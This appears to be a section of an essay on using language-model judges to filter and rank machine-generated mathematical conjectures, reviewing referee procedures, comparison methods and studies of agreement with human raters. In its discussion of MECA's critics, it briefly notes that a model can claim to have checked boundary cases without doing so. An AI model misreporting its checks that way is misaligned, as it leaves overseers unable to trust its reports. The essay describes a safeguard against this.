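In an earlier experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had experts rate research ideas without knowing whether a researcher or a language model had written them. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel, but they were not very consistent. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in two and used one half to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gave 66% for papers at NeurIPS 2021. Research ideas seem to be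 harder to judge than finished work, and a conjecture is closer to an idea.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ratings would change once the ideas had been carried out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, from either a person or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The model's ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas from their pre-execution scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's early lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

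A panel judging at first sight would thus have favoured the wrong group. Adding reviewers would not have prevented this, because the reviewers shared the error of thinking the model's proposals were better than they were. The same could easily happen with conjectures, since a language model is good at producing statements that sound like the opening of an important paper.

This result may not fully apply to mathematics. The study covered 43 projects in one field, and a refuted conjecture may have been well worth posing, whereas a method that fails in an experiment is a disappointment. Reviewers of the finished papers also saw the results, which can affect how exciting they find the original idea. But people learn things about an idea by working on it that they can't see by reading it, and this applies to mathematics at least as much.

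Another First Proof problem is a small example. Robert Lipshitz, Lenhard Ng and Sucharit Sarkar had defined a new kind of geometric object, built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word. They proved in about an hour that every loop in such an object can be shrunk to a point. They then tried "desperately", in Sarkar's words, to prove the corresponding statement for spheres. After two or three hours they looked for a counterexample instead and found one immediately. That morning, the three people who knew the object best would have rated the statement plausible. A panel can allow for this by having experts work on a few of its top-rated conjectures for an afternoon each and then rate them again. At $100 an hour, four hours on each of twenty conjectures would cost another $8,000.

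## Building a language-model judge

A judge that filters a list of conjectures before a panel sees it must cost far less than $26 a review. Asking a chatbot to rate a conjecture's importance from 1 to 10 costs almost nothing and always produces a number. The usefulness of that number depends on what the model can read and compute, which questions it has to answer, whether it scores conjectures one at a time or compares them, and how its answers are turned into a decision.

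The main example here is the judging procedure of Kambhamettu and colleagues, because they published its prompts and budgets. This section follows the conjecture about Wythoff Nim through that procedure.

### What the judge can see

A model given only a bare statement has to judge it from memory. It may notice an undefined symbol, but it can't know about papers that appeared after its training, and it may guess at something a short computation would settle. Kambhamettu and colleagues therefore run their referee as an agent, a model that works in many steps and uses tools. It can read the seed paper, search for other papers, follow citations in both directions and run Python programs, within a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps.

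The agent that writes a conjecture also argues for it in up to 1,500 words, covering the evidence, related results and reasons to work on it. The referee is given only the statement and has to find its own evidence. *MECA* describes a similar precaution. Its last reviewer, the Final Challenger, doesn't see the partial proofs that other agents have built around a conjecture, because a plausible route to a proof could lead it to overlook that the statement is incoherent or not worth proving.

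More text does not always help a judge. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had models rate 232 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and compared the ratings with the reviewers' scores. Averaged over five rating procedures, the correlation was 0.33 when the model read only the title and abstract, and 0.19 when it read a model-written summary of the whole paper. This suggests giving a judge the seed paper itself instead of a summary. It doesn't show that an abstract is better than the full paper, because the summaries lost information.

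### What the referee must establish

In Wythoff Nim, a position is losing if the player about to move loses against good play. The losing positions begin (0,0), (1,2), (3,5), (4,7), and the n-th is (⌊nφ⌋, ⌊nφ²⌋), where φ is the golden ratio and the brackets mean rounding down. In the wider family m-Wythoff Nim, a player may also take different numbers from the two piles if those numbers differ by less than m, so m = 1 is the ordinary game. The generated conjecture is that, for every m, if any finite set of positions is relabeled as wins or losses, the losing positions still follow rounded multiples of fixed numbers, with offsets that a formula predicts. The conjectured number of exceptions among the first K losing positions is at most a constant times log K.

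Kambhamettu and colleagues put the burden of proof on the conjecture. If the referee can't resolve a doubt, it may file an objection or answer "cannot assess", but it may not give a favourable verdict.

One of the special cases behind a verdict of "plausible" is small enough to check by hand. Relabel the empty position (0,0) as a win. In the ordinary game the losing positions become (0,1), (2,2), (3,5), (4,7), and from the third pair on nothing has changed. For m = 2, the original and relabeled games look like this:

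| n | Original losing position | After relabeling (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (0,1) |
| 1 | (1,3) | (2,5) |
| 2 | (2,6) | (3,8) |
| 3 | (4,10) | (4,11) |
| 4 | (5,13) | (6,15) |

The first numbers in the original pairs are n√2 rounded down. After the relabeling they are (n + ½)√2 rounded down, a shift of half a step. Because √2 is irrational, no whole-number shift of the original pattern can match the new one forever, so the seed paper's theorem, which uses whole-number shifts, can't extend unchanged to m = 2. The new conjecture allows for the half step. A referee with a sandbox can test thousands of larger relabelings, but the choice of cases still matters, as the false twin-prime inequality from HypothesiX showed.

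To judge novelty, the referee has to find the older theorem that the conjecture extends, a 2009 result by Urban Larsson on a special family of relabelings. A judge without search tools would have to remember it. The referee also gives the conjecture separate scores from 1 to 3 for interest and for how much resolving it would advance understanding. Two further scores cover ambition and the need for new methods.

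### From objections to a verdict

The referee files each objection as blocking, major or minor. For each, it records the part of the statement at fault, the consequence, and what would resolve the problem. Kambhamettu and colleagues fix a minimum severity for most kinds of objection:

| What the referee finds | Minimum severity | Verdict if confirmed at that severity |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample or a conflict with a known result | Blocking | Fail |
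| The conjecture is already in the literature | Blocking | Fail |
| The conjecture is routine or uninteresting | Blocking | Fail |
| Part of the statement is false, if only in an edge case | Major | Revise |
| The statement can mean two materially different things | Major | Revise |
| A short standard argument settles the conjecture | Minor | Pass |

An easy conjecture can pass, which is reasonable because importance doesn't require difficulty. But calling a conjecture routine can be enough to reject it, just as finding a counterexample can, although "routine" is partly a matter of taste.

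As an invented example, suppose the Wythoff conjecture doesn't specify whether the constant in front of log K may depend on which positions were relabeled. If one constant has to work for every relabeling, the conjecture is false. Relabeling every position in a 1,000-by-1,000 square as losing gives about a million losing positions that mostly don't fit the pattern, while log K is only about 14. For any fixed constant, a large enough square violates the bound. If the constant may depend on the relabeling, these squares are not counterexamples. The referee should therefore file a major objection for lack of clarity and propose a revised statement.

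A model from a different family then checks every blocking or major objection, with a budget of $2 and 40 steps. xAI's Grok 4.7 checks objections from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checks Grok's, and GPT checks Sonnet's. The checker has to open any paper the objection cites and verify any counterexample. It can uphold the objection, lower its severity, reject it as mistaken, or answer that it can't tell. In the invented case, it should uphold the objection, and the conjecture gets the verdict "revise". If the statement had already allowed the constant to depend on the relabeling, the checker should reject the objection.

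The check mainly protects sound conjectures from mistaken objections. Suppose each of three referees finds a defect 60% of the time and raises a mistaken serious objection to a sound conjecture 20% of the time, all independently. If any objection counts, 49% of sound conjectures will receive one. Now add a checker that upholds 90% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones. The share of sound conjectures with an upheld objection falls to 12%, while the share of defective conjectures that pass rises only from 6% to 10%. These rates are invented, and real models probably share some of their errors.

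This arrangement has two gaps. No second model checks the referee's favourable verdicts, so a defect the referee misses goes undetected unless another referee finds it. Also, the referee's instructions put the burden of proof on the conjecture, but the final rule reverses this by passing a conjecture unless a checker upholds a serious objection. If the checker runs out of budget before it can verify a correct objection, the conjecture passes. A fourth verdict, "undecided", would fix this.

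At full budget, three referees cost $10.50 per conjecture, plus up to $2 for each serious objection. This is more than the $7 allowed for generating the conjecture, but much less than the $78 for three reviews by the PhD students.

### Separate critics for validity and value

In Kambhamettu and colleagues' procedure, one referee judges everything about a conjecture. *MECA* uses two critics, one for mathematical validity and one for research value. When a research direction is first proposed, the mathematical critic looks for the weakest claim the direction implies and tries to derive it. The critic must also work through a small or extreme case with an explicit calculation. If its response lacks a specific case, a check of the assumptions or a calculation, an ordinary program changes a pass to "audit incomplete". This safeguard takes little compute and is useful because a model can easily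 claim to have checked the boundary cases without doing so.

The research critic finds the closest known result, discounts its routine consequences, and evaluates what is left. For the Wythoff conjecture, it would discount the seed paper's theorem and Larsson's, then assess whether combining them takes a new idea. It rejects conjectures that only change terminology, add parameters or state easy corollaries.

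Using separate critics keeps a conjecture's strengths from hiding a fatal weakness only if the scoring rule also prevents this. MECA's rubric weights validity at 0.30, value beyond known results at 0.25, difficulty at 0.20, quality of statement at 0.15 and partial progress toward a proof at 0.10. A conjecture with zero for value and full marks for everything else would have a weighted score of 0.75, but it would still fail because the rubric also requires a minimum score for each quality.

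*MECA* reports a test that mostly concerns validity. An automated prover spent up to five hours on each of 100 finished conjectures, proving 35, refuting 11 and leaving 54 unresolved. Six of the unresolved conjectures lacked a necessary assumption and two were ambiguous, so the critics had passed at least eight faulty statements. The test doesn't show whether the research critic judged value correctly, since a prover can settle a dull statement as well as an important one. Another experiment comes a little closer to showing this. Given only older literature, MECA tried to reconstruct the main results of 20 later papers, and a model graded its conjectures at 69 out of 100 on average, against 48 for a simpler system that drafted and revised. But MECA differed from that system in many ways, so the research critic may not be the reason for the higher score.

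Separate roles also don't guarantee independent opinions. In the reconstruction experiment, the whole generating system ran on GPT-5.5, so the same error could affect both a conjecture and the critics' assessment of it. MECA's critics also send conjectures back for repair, which makes the judge part of the generator.

### Three scores and a Lean check

Wong and colleagues' *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* uses a much simpler judge. GPT Pro wrote 20 candidate conjectures and then, with a different prompt, scored each out of ten on three criteria. These were foundationality (whether the conjecture addresses the basic structure of a field instead of a local estimate), novelty, and potential significance (whether a proof could reorganize a field or provide methods for others). The scores ranged from 2.0 to 9.0. Wong and colleagues don't compare them with mathematicians'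 ratings, and they sent all 20 candidates to Lean regardless of score.

Lean parsed all 20 statements. The `exact?` command couldn't close any of them with a theorem from the library, and `aesop` couldn't prove any of them. Passing these routine checks doesn't show that the conjectures are true or new to mathematicians, or that anyone would care about the answers.

The Lean version of a conjecture may not capture its mathematical content. The candidate with the highest scores overall, C013, is about sudden changes in the behaviour of random constraint problems. Its Lean version states that every object X satisfies a relation called `"C013.relation"` if X belongs to the class `"C013.object_class"` and has one "proxy" and four "invariants" with similar labels. Nothing in the statement as printed defines these labels in terms of constraint problems. Without those definitions, a prover's failure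 to prove the statement isn't evidence that the conjecture is deep. Replacing the labels with nonsense words should give the same result.

The lowest-scoring candidates, C012 and C017, are lists of possible research directions rather than single conjectures. GPT Pro gave both 2.0 on every scale, yet both passed all the Lean checks. Since every other candidate passed too, passing doesn't support a candidate's score. A useful formal check would first require a Lean statement that uses real definitions, as the statements in Formal Conjectures do.

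### Rating conjectures or comparing them

After the referees finish, Kambhamettu and colleagues have the three models compare conjectures that came from the same seed paper. The rival to the Wythoff conjecture came from an agent that had tested 406 rectangular relabelings of the ordinary game and proposed a sharper result for them. Each judge receives both statements and any serious objections that the checkers upheld. It has no tools and must treat these objections as established facts. It then picks the more important conjecture, meaning the one that would contribute more to the research community if pursued. It also compares the two on significance, novelty, plausibility, clarity, ambition and insight.

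Each judge answers twice, with the conjectures in opposite orders, because models often favour an item because of its position on the page. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), ten model judges of research ideas kept their verdict after a swap in only 70.6% to 92.5% of cases. An overall preference counts only if the judge chooses the same conjecture both times, and otherwise the result is a tie. The judges preferred the broader Wythoff conjecture.

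Models use rating scales coarsely, which is a strong reason to have them compare conjectures instead of scoring them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference ratings, but picking the top-scoring of four answers achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts got good answers overall. A judge of conjectures might likewise be able to tell which of two seed papers yields better conjectures, but not which of two conjectures from the same paper is better.

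Landesberg then asked the same model which of two answers was better. Over 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which makes the last two figures look better than they would on close calls. In a stricter test that used four answers per prompt and counted tokens, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both for GPT-5 and a smaller model.

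Huang and Zhou give more reason for caution. Their main judge, GPT-4o-mini, ordered the 232 conference papers about equally well by either method, with rank correlations with the reviewers' scores of 0.42 for absolute ratings and 0.41 for comparisons. But the model gave 97% of papers an absolute rating between 6 and 8, so a cut-off at 6 caught only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. Scores based on comparisons caught 66.4%. When Huang and Zhou rescored all 11,513 submissions and moved each method's cut-off to reject the right share of papers, however, absolute ratings led to slightly better decisions. Absolute ratings also did better on the smaller set at equal cost, with a rank correlation of 0.48 when five ratings per paper were averaged.

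The two experiments suggest that comparison helps most when a judge gives many items the same score, and that averaging several ratings of each item is a serious alternative. Landesberg found that averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and neither experiment involved conjectures, so anyone building a judge of conjectures should try both methods on the same set before paying for comparisons.

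Asking a judge to choose between two answers can also produce a preference where there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models gave the answers in each pair nearly identical absolute scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. When asked to choose, the same models still picked a winner, and often picked the other answer when asked again. A judge of conjectures should therefore be able to declare a tie, and comparisons should be repeated to check whether its preferences are stable.

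### The price of comparisons

The most obvious drawback is the number of comparisons. A set of n conjectures has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders takes n(n−1) calls per model, the count given in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026). With three models, ten conjectures need 270 calls, and the 3,776 conjectures from Onda and colleagues' Lean experiment would need about 43 million.

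Most of these calls are unnecessary if a statistical model can fill in the missing results. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Two items of equal strength each win half the time, and an advantage of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it can rank A above C without comparing them directly. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) reports that comparing fewer than 2% of all pairs produced a high-quality ranking of research papers, and *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends the same approach for sets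 of several hundred items. For the Lean conjectures, having three models judge 2% of the pairs in both orders would still take about 855,000 calls.

Comparisons also don't provide an absolute threshold. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so we can't tell from the strengths whether even the best conjecture deserves attention. Kambhamettu and colleagues avoid this problem by having referees pass or fail each conjecture separately. Another remedy is to mix in reference statements of known quality, such as published open problems and routine exercises, and see where the new conjectures rank among them. The references need to cover a wide range of quality. When Huang and Zhou gave their judge examples of papers with known scores, its ratings got worse, probably because most of the examples had middling scores.

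The choices may also be intransitive, which means that a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when a judge goes by the most striking difference in each pair, and A is much broader than B, B much more plausible than C, and C much newer than A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that intransitive choices generally become more common as the compared items get closer in quality, and that GPT-3.5 made more of them than the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer with a stronger judge. Asking for written reasoning before each comparison made the judges more accurate but also more intransitive.

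If a judge prefers conjecture A to B, B to C, and C to A, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three equal strengths, as it would if the judge had found them indistinguishable. The circle is visible only in the individual comparison results.

For a long list, the two methods work best in sequence. Referees or repeated ratings can first remove conjectures that are false, known or routine. Comparisons can then rank the rest, which are often close in quality and likely to tie on an absolute score.

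### How many models, and how to combine them

Adding more models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each choose the better conjecture 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time and costs three times as much as using one judge.

In *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models propose research hypotheses, two judge models agreed on only 63% to 68% of individual comparisons but ranked the tested models in almost the same order. Each tested model's rank depended on many comparisons, so many of the disagreements averaged out. A single conjecture may be compared only a few times, so this stability doesn't carry over to rankings of individual conjectures.

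Drawing the judges from different families makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' procedure, all three judges receive the confirmed objections as facts. If a referee and the checker both misread an old theorem, the mistake influences every comparison. One of the judges also belongs to the same Claude family as the generator and might favour its work. Running some comparisons without the referees' findings would show how much the verdicts depend on them.

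The rule for combining judges' answers should depend on the question. A verified counterexample should be enough to reject a conjecture, even if two other models called it plausible. Importance can't be settled by proof, so a vote or an average makes more sense there, as long as the disagreement is recorded. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also estimates how reliable each judge is, so that votes can be weighted. These estimates can mislead when they are based on agreement among the judges, since two models with the same bias will agree with each other and look reliable.

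### What to log

A mathematician who doubts a verdict should be able to trace how the procedure reached it. The log should therefore contain:

- **The conjecture.** Keep the exact text, its source and every revision. MECA ties each approval to one version and cancels the approval if the mathematical content changes.
- **The judge.** Record the model and its version, the settings, the full prompt, the budget and the date.
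- **The evidence.** Save the search queries, the papers that the judge opened, and any code with its output. Note which cases the judge tested, and the date of the literature search, because a later paper can overturn a verdict of "new".
- **The separate verdicts.** Store the answer for each quality before combining anything, and keep "cannot assess" apart from a middling score.
- **The objections.** Keep the rejected ones as well, with the checker's reasons. A mathematician may see that an objection was right after all.
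- **The comparisons.** Record which pairs the judge saw and how the organizer chose them. Keep both answers from each swap, since a tie that comes from a reversal differs from one that the judge declared.
- **The rule for combining.** Fix the cut-offs, weights and treatment of ties before looking at the results.
- **The failures.** Count the runs that timed out, ran out of money or returned an unusable answer. If these conjectures simply vanish from the list, the judge has rejected them without a reason.

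## Do model ratings agree with human ratings?

An organizer can read in a log how a model judge reached a verdict, but also needs to know whether mathematicians would agree with it. Researchers can test this directly by having people and models judge the same items. They have done so most thoroughly with school contest problems and with research ideas outside mathematics. Two studies from November 2026 used machine-generated conjectures, and each relied on one mathematician for all the human judgments.

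### Contest problems and a crowd

*A Matter of Interest*, which first appeared in November 2025, compares 12 language models with 63 people who had college experience in mathematics. They were recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person rated ten problems for interest and difficulty, on sliders from 0 to 100, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. They could interpret "interesting" however they liked.

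The full set had 18 problems. Eight came from American school contests, eight were variants that the researchers wrote by changing a number, a step or the wording, and two were controls that everyone saw. One contest problem is to find the fewest two-digit numbers that add up to 2024, and its variant uses 500 instead. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers excluded anyone who rated its interest above 90.

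The oldest model was Mistral 7B (September 2023) and the newest was GPT-5 (August 2025). Each model rated every problem 20 times. The R² between a model's average ratings and the participants' averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the participants. The three Mistral models agreed most closely with people on interest, but most of them agreed poorly on difficulty, where models from other companies did better.

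The best model's R² of 0.78 was below the ceiling of about 0.92, so even that model had room to improve. The ceiling comes from applying the Spearman–Brown correction to the correlation of 0.85 between the two halves. Without the correction, the R² between the halves is lower than the model's.

Eighteen problems are also too few to tell which models are best. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.91 for an R² of 0.78, and 0.11 to 0.77 for an R² of 0.48. The addition problem may also inflate the measured agreement. Suppose a model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.60 on the other 17 problems, and both put 28 + 13 four standard deviations below the average of the rest. The correlation over all 18 problems is then 0.79, and R² rises from 0.36 to 0.62, only because the model gave a simple sum a low rating, as people did. Conjectures that have passed automatic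 checks include few cases this easy.

### How opinions spread

A model's average rating can match the human average even if the two sets of ratings are distributed very differently. *A Matter of Interest* therefore also compares the distributions, using the Wasserstein distance. For each problem, this is the smallest average distance that ratings would have to move along the scale from 0 to 100 to turn one distribution into the other. If half the participants rate a problem 20 and half rate it 80, while a model rates it 50 every time, the averages are equal but the distance is 30.

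The distance between the ratings of two halves of the participants was 9.5 points. Mistral 7B was the closest single model to the participants, at 12.4, and most of the others were between 18 and 22, with GPT-5 at 21.2. Mistral 7B's result was measured with temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, at 1. At 0.3, its distance was 19.0, about the same as the others'. Much of its resemblance to a group of people therefore came from random variation between runs rather than a range of tastes.

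Pooling ratings from several models gave a closer match to human ratings. The researchers tried every combination of two or more of the 12 models, and the best one, o3 with the three Mistral models, had a distance of 9.07. With thousands of combinations and only 18 problems, one could match well by luck, but when the researchers chose pools on some of the problems and tested them on the rest, the distance was still 9.13. On its own, o3 was the worst match of the 12, and o3 with GPT-5 was the worst pool, at 20.6. Variety among the models in a pool matters more than how closely each one matches people.

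An organizer might use such a pool to predict how much people will disagree about a conjecture, but the pool wouldn't identify the people who care about the conjecture and so might work on it.

### Interest and difficulty

The participants treated interest and difficulty as related but different. The R² between a person's interest and difficulty ratings averaged 0.47, but it varied widely between people. It was between 0.90 and 0.96 for the four models that *A Matter of Interest* classes as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and 0.86 for GPT-5. Only Mistral 7B (0.41) and Llama 4 Scout (0.62) had much lower values.

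Part of this gap may come from the method. Each participant's figure rests on ten single ratings, and careless slider movements weaken any correlation. A model that answers 20 times gives steadier results. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.47 and 0.96, though, and the length of the models' reasoning fits the same pattern. On these problems, the reasoning models wrote more before giving high ratings for either interest or difficulty. On Olympiad problems, length was no longer linked to interest, perhaps because the models needed a long time to understand every problem.

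When rating conjectures, a judge that rates hard problems as interesting will wrongly favour a huge but routine computation over an important statement with a short proof, such as Euclid's theorem on primes. Asking for difficulty and interest separately doesn't prevent this, since the researchers already did that. An organizer can at least check for it by calculating the correlation between the two scores over the whole list. If the correlation is close to 1, the interest score adds almost no information to the difficulty score.

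### What Olympiad competitors value

Prolific participants aren't mathematicians, so the researchers also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each competitor saw one common problem and three others drawn at random from past shortlists. Most problems therefore received only one or two ratings, too few to compare people and models problem by problem. The survey can't show whether models rank hard problems the way strong young mathematicians do.

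It does allow a comparison of reasons. The competitors rated how important eleven factors generally are in making a problem interesting, such as a surprising result or ideas that are useful elsewhere. Their answers to every question covered the whole range from "not important" to "very important". The researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times. Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, and only Mistral 7B and Mistral's 24B model resembled the competitors.

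Competitors' three most common reasons for finding a particular problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution without sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. The last two depend on the solution, which competitors could read before rating the problem. An open conjecture has no known solution, so even perfect agreement between people and models on Olympiad problems would not show how they judge a statement alone.

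### Problems written by models

The most relevant part of *A Matter of Interest* for generated conjectures is a small follow-up experiment. Three models, Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3, each wrote 30 contest problems. The researchers removed 12 invalid problems, all by Mistral 7B, and had 30 new Prolific participants rate 24 of the rest. Each problem received 15 ratings. The participants didn't know that models had written the problems.

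On these problems, the best model judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 (R² = 0.11). With 24 problems, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.08 to 0.65, which includes zero. The models that had matched people better on the original, human-written problems did no better on these, and if anything slightly worse.

The researchers suggest that model-written problems differ in kind from human-written ones, because a map of the texts put the two in different regions. A simpler explanation is that the set had nothing like 28 + 13. When all the items are reasonable contest problems, people and models have fewer obvious differences to agree on. Either explanation suggests that models would also be less reliable judges of generated conjectures, which also come from models and are often close in quality.

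The participants' ratings may also be unreliable. A Mistral 7B problem asks for the remainder when d is divided by another number, given that d = −2w + 17 and 2d − 6w − 6 = 0. As printed, these equations make d equal to 11.4, so the question has no ordinary answer. It still came second in its batch, with an average interest of 75.3. A model that correctly rated this problem low would agree less with the participants.

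### Research ideas and the scientists who rate them

Studies of research ideas have used more qualified judges. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024), an early large study, invited 267 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, Germany's network of research institutes, and 110 took part. GPT-4 wrote more than 4,400 ideas, each for a joint project between the rater and an unnamed colleague. The average rating for interest was 2.40 out of 5 and the most common was 1, though about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5.

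Gu and Krenn asked the leaders whether an idea deserved further thought, which they distinguished from importance because an important idea can be obvious. Their results suggest that the distinction matters. The leaders were slightly less interested in ideas built on pairs of concepts that a program predicted would be highly cited than in ideas built on random pairs, although chance could explain the difference. A language model could predict the leaders' interest to some extent without being trained on the ratings. But only one person rated each idea, so the model's accuracy can't be compared with how well people agree with each other.

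*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked its model judges against human ratings. Its system gives models a database of condensed findings from AI papers to draw on when proposing research ideas. Three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. The ideas came from six systems, all using GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, and covered 12 topics in AI research, none in mathematics.

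Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five model judges, at 0.43. All the model judges were recent, and the stronger ones agreed more with the experts. Agreement was lowest on soundness for both people and models, and soundness was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

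Whether 0.59 is as good as an expert depends on the comparison behind it, which Liu and colleagues describe only as one with "the human scores". If they compared GPT-6 Astra with each expert separately and averaged the results, the model did about as well as another expert would. If they first averaged the three experts' scores, the standard is less noisy and a fair comparison is harder to pass. With single experts correlating at 0.57, a fourth expert would correlate with the average of three at

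$$\frac{0.57}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.57)/3}} \approx 0.67,$$

and the model would be somewhat worse than that expert. With 72 ideas, the interval around 0.59 is roughly 0.42 to 0.72, so the data can't settle the matter in either case.

Correlation also doesn't measure how generous a judge is. In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the ideas from one of the *InsightPro* workflows an average of 4.18 out of 5 for importance, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same ideas 3.26. A rule such as "keep everything above 4" could therefore keep many more ideas with GPT-6 Astra as the judge, even if both models ranked the ideas identically.

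A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found far less agreement. Models read the question behind a scientist's own recent paper and proposed hypotheses to answer it. The scientist then rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and willingness to pursue them. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. It left out mathematics, partly because mathematicians rarely present their work as testing a hypothesis.

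The judges were three systems from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research agent built on o4-mini that could search the web. None of their ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any quality. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores helped little.

Some of the low correlation could come from differences in how strict the scientists were, because each scientist rated only five hypotheses. Comparing two hypotheses that the same scientist rated removes those differences, but the models still picked the one the scientist found more novel only 53% to 61% of the time. For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that independent conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time.

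*InsightPro* probably found so much more agreement partly because its models were about a year newer. The human standard was also different. Its experts scored ideas on 12 topics against general criteria, whereas the scientists judged answers to a question on which they had just written a paper. The scientists knew what they had already tried and which effects were too small to measure. They also knew that a machine had written the hypotheses, which may have put some of them off.

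A model can learn some of the scientists' taste from examples. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. On 69% of the pairs it hadn't seen, a version for biology picked the hypothesis that the scientist found more novel. A model judge that agrees poorly with specialists might therefore improve if it learned from enough of their past judgments, but nobody has collected that many for conjectures.

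### Conjectures with a known answer

In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a mathematician as judges of conjectures. In their main experiment, they hid a theorem from a published paper, gave a model the definitions and assumptions that lead up to it, and asked for a conjecture. Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model from Google, then scored the conjecture from 0 to 1.

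To test this judge, one mathematician scored 15 other conjectures, written by o3-mini, without seeing Gemma's scores. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.85. Gemma's scores were 0.16 higher on average, and the typical gap on a single conjecture was 0.27, more than a quarter of the scale.

The scoring guide covers clarity, substance, plausibility in simple cases, usefulness and relevance to the hidden theorem, which the judge can see. This last criterion may explain much of the agreement. Gemma also scored how closely each conjecture matched the hidden theorem, and these scores correlated with the mathematician's quality ratings at 0.58, almost as well as its quality scores did. The model and the mathematician may have agreed mainly about which conjectures resembled a theorem that somebody had already thought worth publishing, and a judge of new conjectures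 would have no such theorem for comparison.

### New conjectures and one expert

Kambhamettu and colleagues ran the test closest to the real task, comparing two ways of generating conjectures. One agent built a graph as it read, in which each node was a theorem and each arrow recorded what changed between an earlier theorem and a later one, such as a weaker assumption or a wider setting. The other agent had no prescribed method. Each agent proposed one conjecture for each of 30 seed papers, and the three 2026 models that had refereed the conjectures chose between the two.

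The models preferred the graph-guided conjecture in 50 of the 90 judgments and its rival in 29, with 11 ties. The graph-guided conjecture therefore won 63% of the 79 untied judgments, and each of the three models preferred it more often than its rival. These judgments aren't independent, because models that read the same two statements and the same objections will often be influenced by the same things. Treating them as independent gives a p-value of 0.02. When Kambhamettu and colleagues instead counted each seed paper as one unit, the share was again 63%, but the interval widened to between 47% and 79% and the p-value rose to 0.13. Chance could produce a result like this even if neither method were better.

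The models favoured the graph-guided conjecture over its rival on significance, by 103 comparisons to 54, but favoured the rival on plausibility, by 84 to 39. These counts include both orders of presentation, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Counted by seed paper, each difference has a p-value of 0.07.

The trade-off makes sense because a broader conjecture has more potential but also more ways to be false. A similar trade-off appeared when the freely working agent had to use the papers that the graph-building agent had found. The models then judged its conjectures less novel (15 to 40) but more plausible (52 to 28).

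The overall preference depends on the question asked. When asked which conjecture was more important, the models mostly chose the one they judged more significant. An organizer looking for statements that are likely to be true could use the same judgments to justify choosing the other conjecture.

A mathematician who collaborated on the study was an author on 12 of the seed papers, all in algebra. This expert compared the two conjectures for each paper without knowing which method had produced which. The expert preferred the graph-guided conjecture for eight papers and the other for four. The expert agreed with the majority of the models on nine of the 12 papers, with a kappa of 0.47.

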